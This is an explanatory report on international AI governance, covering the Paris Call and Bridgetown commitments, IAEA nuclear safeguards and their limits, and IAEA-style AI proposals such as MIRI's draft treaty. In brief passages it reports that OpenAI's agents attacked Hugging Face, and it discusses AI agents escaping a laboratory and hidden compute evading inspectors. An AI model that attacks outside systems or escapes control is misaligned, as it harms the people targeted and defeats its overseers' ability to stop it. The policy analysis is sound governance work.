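The first is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive material, and to create a public repository for them. If they do this, a government without its own testing institute could at least read the signatories' results.

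In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". That phrase is probably the most valuable in the text, because it covers the period before release, when the EU's powers are in doubt and most of OpenAI's trouble happened. The commitment would not have helped much in July, though, because OpenAI could already stop its test but was slow to see the need.

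Developers also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording leaves companies plenty of room to refuse, since they could call almost any level of access appropriate. The signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little for American companies for now because the United States has no binding federal standards.

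The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. The signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing news of serious ones between companies and governments, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments made a firmer promise that whistleblowers should get confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.

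Copies of the declaration differ on verification, so the signatories seem to have argued over it, or at least changed their minds. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" as a fourth. None of the three commitments sets up a way to verify anything.

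The list of signatories also changed. Six countries signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed that day, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch list from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. By November 23, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

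As of November 10, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed Macron's declaration, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is weak, and it does lack deadlines, penalties and shared limits on risk. Macron has suggested adding some pressure by making market access conditional on accepting its principles. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

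### What did the Barbados summit ask for?

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The Paris meeting had concentrated on the companies that build frontier models, but the Bridgetown Call to Action is mostly about the countries that buy them, so it appeals for investment in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua.

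Development policy is connected to safety because a government cannot test a model without computers and people who know how to use them. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, reported support at the summit for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's government saw this as a response to the September call by Stubb and Støre.

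In a conversation with Guterres, Mottley agreed that a small state should have a "kill switch" for foreign AI models in an emergency, and said that it has to be "a condition of the sale". A country could write this into its contracts without waiting for a treaty. However, the switch would cut off only that country's own access. Barbados could use it to shut off a chatbot that its hospitals had bought, but not to stop an AI agent attacking those hospitals from a server in Virginia.

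The framework that Guterres wants within a year would also include basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise take part (allAfrica). The day after the summit, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify" risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

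A year is very short for an international agreement. The General Assembly took almost a year to go from adopting the idea of a scientific panel, in September 2024, to passing the resolution that created one. A framework of voluntary measures might be ready by late 2027, and the Dialogue's second session, due in New York that year, would be an obvious place to work on it. Guterres will not be able to push for it as Secretary-General, because his term ends this December. He has not explained who would carry out the independent oversight or what would happen to a company that refused it.

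### Can any of them bind a state?

The Council of Europe has gone furthest towards binding law, with an AI convention that non-European countries can also join. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed the convention, but China has not. Signing expresses an intention to join, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. Too few had done so by the end of 2025.

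States that ratify the convention must make sure that their public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they may either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An attack on a hospital during a test might well meet that condition, but the developer's own government would have to decide what to do about it. The convention provides for meetings of its members and regular reports, but it has no inspectors.

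The UN Security Council has much stronger powers on paper. It can impose duties on every state when it finds a threat to international peace. In 2004 it used this power to require all countries to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. In principle, it could use the same power to require all countries to supervise frontier AI developers. The Council met on AI on September 23, 2026, and Guterres warned that week that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)). But the United States and China, where the companies that most need supervising are based, could each veto a supervision requirement.

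### Can any of them inspect a company or stop a system?

None of these bodies can enter an AI company's offices or order it to switch off a model. The European Commission can do both to some extent, but only under EU law and for the European market. Several of the international bodies depend on members that have access to models. For instance, Britain's institute can tell its partners in the network what it found in a model if the developer let it test the model and share the results.

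If AI agents escaped from a laboratory today, the most useful international help would probably be a quick warning from one government to another. The signatories of the Paris Call have agreed that this is a good idea, and cybersecurity agencies have contacts in other countries. But no international body is responsible for receiving the developer's report and passing it on to every country at risk. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres described the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, as "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to a few companies.

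## How does the IAEA work, and how far is AI comparable with nuclear technology?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter a country's nuclear plants and check whether the government is keeping its promises, a power that the international bodies on AI lack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Guterres have both proposed a similar agency for AI. Afina and Lewis noted these proposals in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), but argued that the two technologies are very different. The IAEA also took decades to build and still fails in some of the hardest cases.

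### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946, less than a year after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and do all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Others also attribute the plan's failure to secrecy, domestic politics and the early Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

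President Dwight Eisenhower tried something less ambitious. He told the UN in December 1953 that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone" (quoted in The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age*, 2025). His Atoms for Peace programme proposed a new agency to spread civilian nuclear technology and try to keep it out of weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to turn public attention away from the bomb and make nuclear technology seem legitimate despite its risks. Eighty-one countries approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and the IAEA opened in July 1957, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore.

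The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian technology. In September 2026 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, listed training, technology transfer and cancer treatment among the things it offers, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

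In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) writes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it also produced much of the system that now limits them. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, for example, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Still, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people expected. President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. *AI for Peace* (Roberts, 2019) gives Eisenhower's programme much of the credit because it led to inspections and later to the NPT. Many countries also held back because they relied on American protection or decided that a bomb was not worth building.

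### How do inspectors check a country?

The IAEA calls its system of accounting and inspections "safeguards". For most countries in the NPT it works roughly like this:

1. The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. It also describes the layout of each plant and how material will move through it, beginning when it decides to build the plant.
2. The plant's operator keeps accounts of the material, and the government sends regular reports to the IAEA.
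3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what is actually in the plant. They count items, take measurements and samples, and check the seals and cameras that they left on earlier visits.
4. The agency's staff draw a conclusion about each country every year. If they find a serious problem, the Director General takes it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 countries, which decides whether the country has broken its agreement.
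5. The Board reports a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The IAEA can stop its technical help to a country that breaks the rules, but it cannot fine the government or force its way into a site. Any serious punishment depends on the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) notes that people commonly think of a significant quantity as enough for one bomb like the one dropped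 on Nagasaki.

The agency also considers how quickly someone could turn the material into parts for a bomb. The table combines the agency's estimates with the detection goals that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists describes in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
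|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency can relax these goals in countries where it has found no sign of secret work. Some critics think the quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to about 1 kg.

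### Why is missing plutonium hard to find?

The accounting is simple in principle. Inspectors take the plant's opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and subtract the stock that is left at the end:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The European Nuclear Society defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the real inventory and the account books. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 592 kg left. The plant should have 600 kg according to its books (500 + 8,000 − 7,900), so 8 kg, or one significant quantity, is missing.

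However, nobody can measure plutonium perfectly in a plant full of pipes, tanks and radioactive liquid. A 1% error on the 8,000 kg that passes through in a year would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 8 kg, enough for one bomb, appears to be missing, the cause could be theft or measurement error.

An inspector who accused the government every time the books were 8 kg short would raise many false alarms. Under its old standard for judging its own accounting, the agency aimed for a 95% chance of detecting a real loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To be detectable within both targets, a loss must be about 3.29 times the measurement error, because each target needs a margin of about 1.645 times the error. In this example, that is about 263 kg. Lyman cites an estimate of 246 kg for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which is for a slightly smaller flow of plutonium and assumes one full stocktake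 a year. Both figures are more than 30 significant quantities.

Real plants have had large amounts of nuclear material unaccounted for. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the missing amount had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but inspectors could not rule out diversion using their measurements alone. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and took more than two years after the shortfall became public to bring it below 10 kg.

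Nuclear material accounts can be useful even when they are imprecise. At the Thorp plant in Sellafield, England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium over several months before anyone confirmed the leak in 2005. Several of the plant's safety indicators were not working, and the first warning came from the staff who kept the plutonium accounts.

Cameras, seals and surprise visits make it harder to remove plutonium unnoticed, so inspectors do not rely on accounting records alone. But even the most physical and measurable part of the IAEA's work leaves plenty of room for doubt. Inspectors of AI would have to look for forbidden training runs or dangerous abilities, which are less definite than 8 kg of plutonium.

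### What went wrong in Iraq and North Korea?

Iraq was a party to the NPT and accepted inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had mostly been checking the material Iraq declared rather than searching for hidden material.

In 1993 the agency began changing its methods so that inspectors would also check whether a country's declaration was complete. In 1997 its members agreed on the Additional Protocol, which requires governments that adopt it to report more of their activities, including uranium mining. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and collect dust and other samples to look for traces of secret work. But adoption is voluntary, and Lyman reports that even the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol would not guarantee the discovery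 of every hidden site.

The inspectors did better in North Korea, where their samples suggested in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspicious waste sites, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for several years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT a month later. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

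The NPT lets a country leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea could therefore learn about nuclear technology as a member, leave, and build a bomb. An AI treaty with a similar exit clause would be even riskier if a country could keep its data centres and trained models after leaving.

### How did the IAEA lose access in Iran?

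Iran is the most serious current case. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. This stockpile contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, but they have been unable to verify it since Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

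The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the strikes began.

Access worsened after another war broke out on February 28, 2026. Grossi said in September that the agency had to withdraw its inspectors and had carried out only one inspection in the country in more than six months, at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*). Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month but still could not visit the bombed sites.

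The US energy secretary recalled at the same meeting that the Board had already taken the step needed to report Iran's violations to the Security Council. In October, Grossi told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor (2026), *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). But on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). They argued there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

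Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet. Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while President Trump was threatening more attacks. It also raised concerns about confidentiality after the United States offered a reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

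Iran still has a legal duty to let the inspectors in, but its fears are understandable. If a country thinks its enemies might use inspection reports to choose targets, it will want to reveal less. The same problem could arise if inspectors of AI had to record the locations and security arrangements of the world's largest data centres.

Inspections can also succeed after years of obstruction. In September 2026 Grossi announced that the IAEA had resolved its outstanding questions about nuclear work under Syria's former ruler, Bashar al-Assad, and he credited the new government's openness. But the agency had waited for a government willing to cooperate, and waiting would not help much with an AI system that was already spreading.

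### Is there something physical to control?

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips. Proposals for AI controls usually treat these chips as the counterpart of nuclear material. Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this similarity in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but they think the differences matter more overall.

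Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn are less convinced. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they point out that smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced chips to China despite American export controls, and that better algorithms can achieve more with the same chips. The second problem has no good nuclear equivalent. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends largely on physics, so the IAEA has used the same figure of 8 kg for decades, whereas a compute threshold can become outdated within a few years.

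The finished products are even less alike. Moving a reactor or a set of centrifuges across a border takes time and is fairly easy to notice. But once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can copy them around the world in minutes. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's protections by training it further.

Vermeer compares this with encryption software. The United States tried to use export controls to keep strong encryption from spreading, but the code was too easy to share and American free-speech law made the controls legally doubtful. The lesson for AI is probably to concentrate on the period before a model's release. Nuclear officials similarly put most of their effort into material, weapons tests and missiles, because they could not take back a leaked secret.

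### Does it matter that companies build AI?

The US government tightly controlled nuclear technology at first. A 1946 law gave a federal commission ownership of all American material that could fuel a bomb. By contrast, companies dominate AI. In 2023 they built 51 notable models while governments built two, according to figures that Klyman and Piliero cite.

Private ownership makes inspection harder but does not rule it out. The IAEA can already inspect plants run by companies because their governments require them to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. A government that joined an AI agreement would need similar power over its own developers. The United States would have to pass a federal law before it could promise other countries much.

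AI also has many more everyday uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas people use AI in offices, hospitals, schools and almost every kind of software. Strict controls on AI would therefore affect much more of the economy. They could also be harder to design, because the same AI model may help one person find a new medicine and another make a nerve agent.

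Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology has a much sharper line between peaceful and military work than AI does. They say that enriching uranium to weapons grade and extracting plutonium from used fuel have no peaceful purpose. That is too strong, since Japan built the Rokkasho plant to extract plutonium for power stations. Röhrlich cites this supposedly sharp line as an example of how simple historical comparisons can mislead. But an inspector can at least measure how enriched uranium is. The fuel at Bushehr is 4.5% uranium-235, and a weapon normally needs about 90%. No single measurement would be enough for an inspector to judge whether an AI model is safe.

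The number of civil uses affects the bargain too. In the 1950s Eisenhower could offer reactors and training that most countries could not get on their own. Today people can download capable AI models for free, so an AI agency would have to offer governments something scarcer, perhaps computing power, to persuade them to accept inspections.

### Would it take an AI disaster?

When diplomats negotiated nuclear controls, people already knew that a bomb could destroy a city. Vermeer thinks that Hiroshima, Nagasaki, later weapons tests and the Chernobyl accident created a level of fear that AI might never cause. In 2024 he found that accounts of AI catastrophes were less detailed than plans for nuclear war. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face, which is a real example of loss of control, but the attack did not kill anyone.

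A disaster may not be enough, however. The Baruch Plan failed while the memory of Hiroshima was fresh. According to one study in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. If that is right, Washington and Beijing would need to see the AI race as a danger to themselves, but fear of each other might at first push them to speed up.

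The nuclear system also took a long time to develop. The IAEA opened three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. The NPT took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, and the agency adopted the Additional Protocol only in 1997, after Iraq had exposed the weakness of the earlier inspections. AI developers release new models every few months. RSIS argues that AI regulators can avoid some of the delay by learning from an experienced agency. That seems reasonable for technical matters, such as how to keep inspection data confidential, but it would not do much to help the United States and China resolve a disagreement faster.

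### Do the differences make the comparison useless?

Many experts think copying the IAEA would be a mistake. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards give real confidence about nuclear material but doubts that the model suits AI. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an equivalent agency for AI unlikely. He argued that developers may keep advanced work secret, that AI has too many users and spreads quickly, and that people can build it into many other systems. He called verification "technically practically impossible".

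Kozyulin was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, which would be the hardest kind of agreement to check. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs would involve far fewer places and people. His argument is much stronger against an agency monitoring everyone who uses AI than against one inspecting a few dozen data centres.

Grossi, the head of the IAEA, came out against global control of AI in July 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026) described him more mildly, as sceptical. In both accounts, he does not seem to recommend copying the IAEA, though it is the organisation people most often suggest as a model.

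Horowitz and Kahn object to the wider nuclear system, which they call "essentially an export cartel". Cartels work only when their members control something that others cannot get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has nothing like that. This is a fair criticism of plans that depend on denying countries chips, but it is less convincing against inspections. Groups of supplier countries agree on the rules for nuclear exports, and the IAEA is not part of those groups. Two countries could agree to inspect each other's data centres even if both could make all the chips they wanted.

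Hatz probably offers the best defence of the comparison. She argues that nuclear history can be useful even if nuclear technology is not very similar to AI. It gives people words for discussing rivalry and deterrence, and warnings about policies that failed. The Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that China is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that looks like a way to preserve an American lead. The plan also shows that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology, even though they decided against it.

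In Vermeer's view, whether a nuclear-style system would suit AI depends on how AI develops. It could suit AI that threatens widespread harm, is expensive to build and needs equipment that inspectors can monitor, but not cheap systems that anyone could run at home. Frontier models and ordinary chatbots may need different rules, so a government does not have to base its rules for all AI on one comparison.

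Copying the NPT's unequal treatment of its members would be a problem even for the most expensive models. Each of the five recognised nuclear powers gives the IAEA a list of civilian nuclear sites, which need not be complete, and the agency chooses some to inspect. This was workable because the treaty's main purpose was to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Most frontier AI companies are in the United States and China, two of those five powers. If an AI agency gave them the same privileges, its inspectors would have the least access in the countries where they needed it most.

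## What has been proposed on the model of the IAEA?

People have used the phrase "an IAEA for AI" to mean very different things. Some want an office that helps governments coordinate, while others want an agency that could forbid large training runs anywhere in the world. Most proposals leave open which countries would join and what would happen to a company that refused an inspection.

### What did OpenAI ask for in 2023?

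The best-known proposal came from OpenAI, a company that the agency would have to inspect. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about AI far beyond human ability. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA".

The proposed agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, set security requirements and limit how widely a company deployed them. The proposal suggests tracking compute and energy use to find these projects, but it gives no figure for the threshold, list of members or penalty for refusing. It also raises the possibility of an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve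 each year, which a new organisation might enforce.

OpenAI's proposal would have left some matters to individual countries, including what an AI is allowed to say. This was sensible, because the United States and China were unlikely to agree on acceptable speech. The proposal would also have exempted models well below the threshold from licences and audits, which suited OpenAI because the exemption would have covered the products it was selling at the time.

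Companies were supposed to first adopt parts of the system voluntarily, and individual countries would then put it into law. Some of this has happened, through voluntary testing and the EU's AI Act. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, outside investigators still needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate.

Afina and Lewis objected that AI is intangible and would be hard to contain. The objection applies less to OpenAI's suggestion of tracking compute, which would start before there was a finished model to copy.

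### Would the agency promote AI as well as police it?

At a news conference on June 12, 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN was considering a global AI watchdog like the IAEA (Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023)). He put the threat on a par with nuclear war (Massoud's *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (2023)). His support gave the idea much more diplomatic weight, but he did not say what powers the agency would have, and only UN member states could create it.

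The IAEA both promotes and inspects nuclear technology. An AI agency with both jobs might be slow to announce that a popular system was dangerous. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly for that reason.

However, governments may expect help with computing power in return for accepting inspections. The global fund for AI that Guterres announced in July 2026 could pay for that help, and a separate agency could do the inspecting.

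### How did the idea change in 2024?

Guterres's advisory body on AI considered an agency in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, but did not recommend one at that point. It thought states might later need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce rules if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. It did not define how serious the risks would have to be or who would decide. Hickok and colleagues credit the report with moving the UN's discussion from principles to the design of institutions.

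*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in October 2024, is much more ambitious. It proposes prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years and setting up an International AI Safety Commission under a treaty. The commission would set compute limits and lower them as algorithms improved, whereas the IAEA mostly checks promises that governments have already made. The paper also proposes a tribunal and a joint international laboratory for advanced research.

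The most detailed proposal came a year later from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty and the reasons for each article.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Powers | Members | Sanctions |
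|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A capability or compute threshold, with no figure | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment | Not specified | Not specified |
| Guterres, 2023 | Not specified | A watchdog similar to the IAEA | UN members would decide | Not specified |
| UN advisory body, 2024 | More serious and concentrated risks | Monitoring, verification and enforcement, if states later want them | UN members would decide | Not specified |
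| ControlAI, 2024 | Compute limits and a ban on superintelligence | Set and lower the limits, license developers | Countries that join a treaty | A tribunal would hear cases |
| MIRI's team, 2025 | Compute limits, undeclared chips, forbidden research | Approve, monitor and stop training; track chips | Led by the United States and China, open to all | Extra restrictions, loss of chips, economic sanctions, disruption of the project |

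### What would MIRI's draft forbid?

Scher and colleagues think that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They would therefore stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades, but let people keep using existing models. Their main limits are numerical, and the fourth is measured in units of the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

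| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | A training run needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may carry out a further training run this large on an existing model |
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may train a new model |
| 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared and monitored site |

The draft's ban on new models would begin at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Above their thresholds, the EU and California laws only add duties for developers. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. For these existing models, the draft would restrict only further training.

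The limit on chips would help enforce the limit on training. A small laboratory could keep an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, but a forbidden training run on it would be impractically slow. At half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

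This works only as long as algorithms stay roughly the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen chips could complete in a week, would achieve what had previously taken 10^24.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the agency would classify each restricted activity as "controlled", meaning that governments must monitor it, or "prohibited". Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

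Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make monitoring conceivable. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and much of the relevant knowledge is already public.

In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a First Amendment challenge. A 1946 law made certain nuclear information secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on this secrecy doctrine. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to defend in a free society, but without it the compute limits would become less useful every year.

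Governments would also monitor the factories that make AI chips and normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. This is possible because the industry is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate its membership, but it already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT, through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

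### One data centre under the draft rules

Suppose Norway has joined the agreement and a Norwegian company owns a data centre with 2,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed above, the data centre could reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in under six days.

Norway has 120 days from the start of the agreement to find and declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. It sends the agency, the Coalition Technical Body, a register of each site's location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It must update this register at least every 90 days. The company keeps its building and its chips but has to accept continuous monitoring, which may include inspectors and cameras on site. If it wants to move or buy chips, Norway must give the agency 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies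 that they have been destroyed.

The company can keep running existing models for its customers. In the spring it decides to train a model for reading medical scans, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The job would take only about three days, but it exceeds the 10^22 FLOP threshold, so Norway must report it in advance and give the agency supervised access to all the code and training data. The training may use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must each agree in writing. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run if the model shows "worrisome" abilities or behaviour, though "worrisome" would need a definition. Hardly any other proposal includes a trigger for a pause.

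Both inspectors approve the run, and it goes well. But the company has kept another 300 H100-equivalents off the register, in a warehouse outside Bergen. It starts training a general-purpose model there, and the training would reach 10^24 FLOP after 39 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000, so a warehouse with 300 could easily escape notice.

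On day 12 an engineer reports the warehouse through the agency's anonymous channel. Member states must protect her from retaliation and offer her asylum if she needs it. On day 14 Sweden raises the matter with Norway, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Norway replies on day 19 that the warehouse is empty. Sweden then asks for a challenge inspection, which it could have requested immediately.

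The Executive Council makes the decision. At first its only members are the United States and China, and both must agree. The articles on inspections and disputes set no deadline for them, but suppose they take three days. Norway then has 24 hours to open the warehouse, and in the meantime officials from another member country may search people and vehicles leaving it. Norway and Sweden must both accept the inspectors. A country can face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

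The inspectors enter on day 23 and find a training run that has used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the level at which training is banned, but the run passed the 10^22 FLOP limit within its first ten hours without approval. The chips were also undeclared. Norway is in breach even if the company deceived its officials, because each government must ensure that all such clusters are declared and monitored. Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised development that breaks the training limits also counts automatically as an attempt to build superintelligence.

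The Council can now find a violation. It may impose extra monitoring, make Norway give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues describe a gradual escalation that starts with diplomacy and economic pressure and could end with countries disrupting the project by other means. Norway would presumably shut down the warehouse and prosecute the company long before that.

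In this case the agreement worked in time. The same procedure would have been too slow at the main data centre, because a forbidden run there would take less than six days and Norway had five days just to explain itself. Large sites therefore need inspectors stationed there in advance.

### Who could veto a finding?

The outcome would probably be different if the warehouse were in Nevada. The Council decides only by consensus, so the United States would have to approve an inspection of its own territory and then agree that it had broken the rules. China could likewise block action on a site in Guizhou. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for the Council, can find a country in breach by majority vote.

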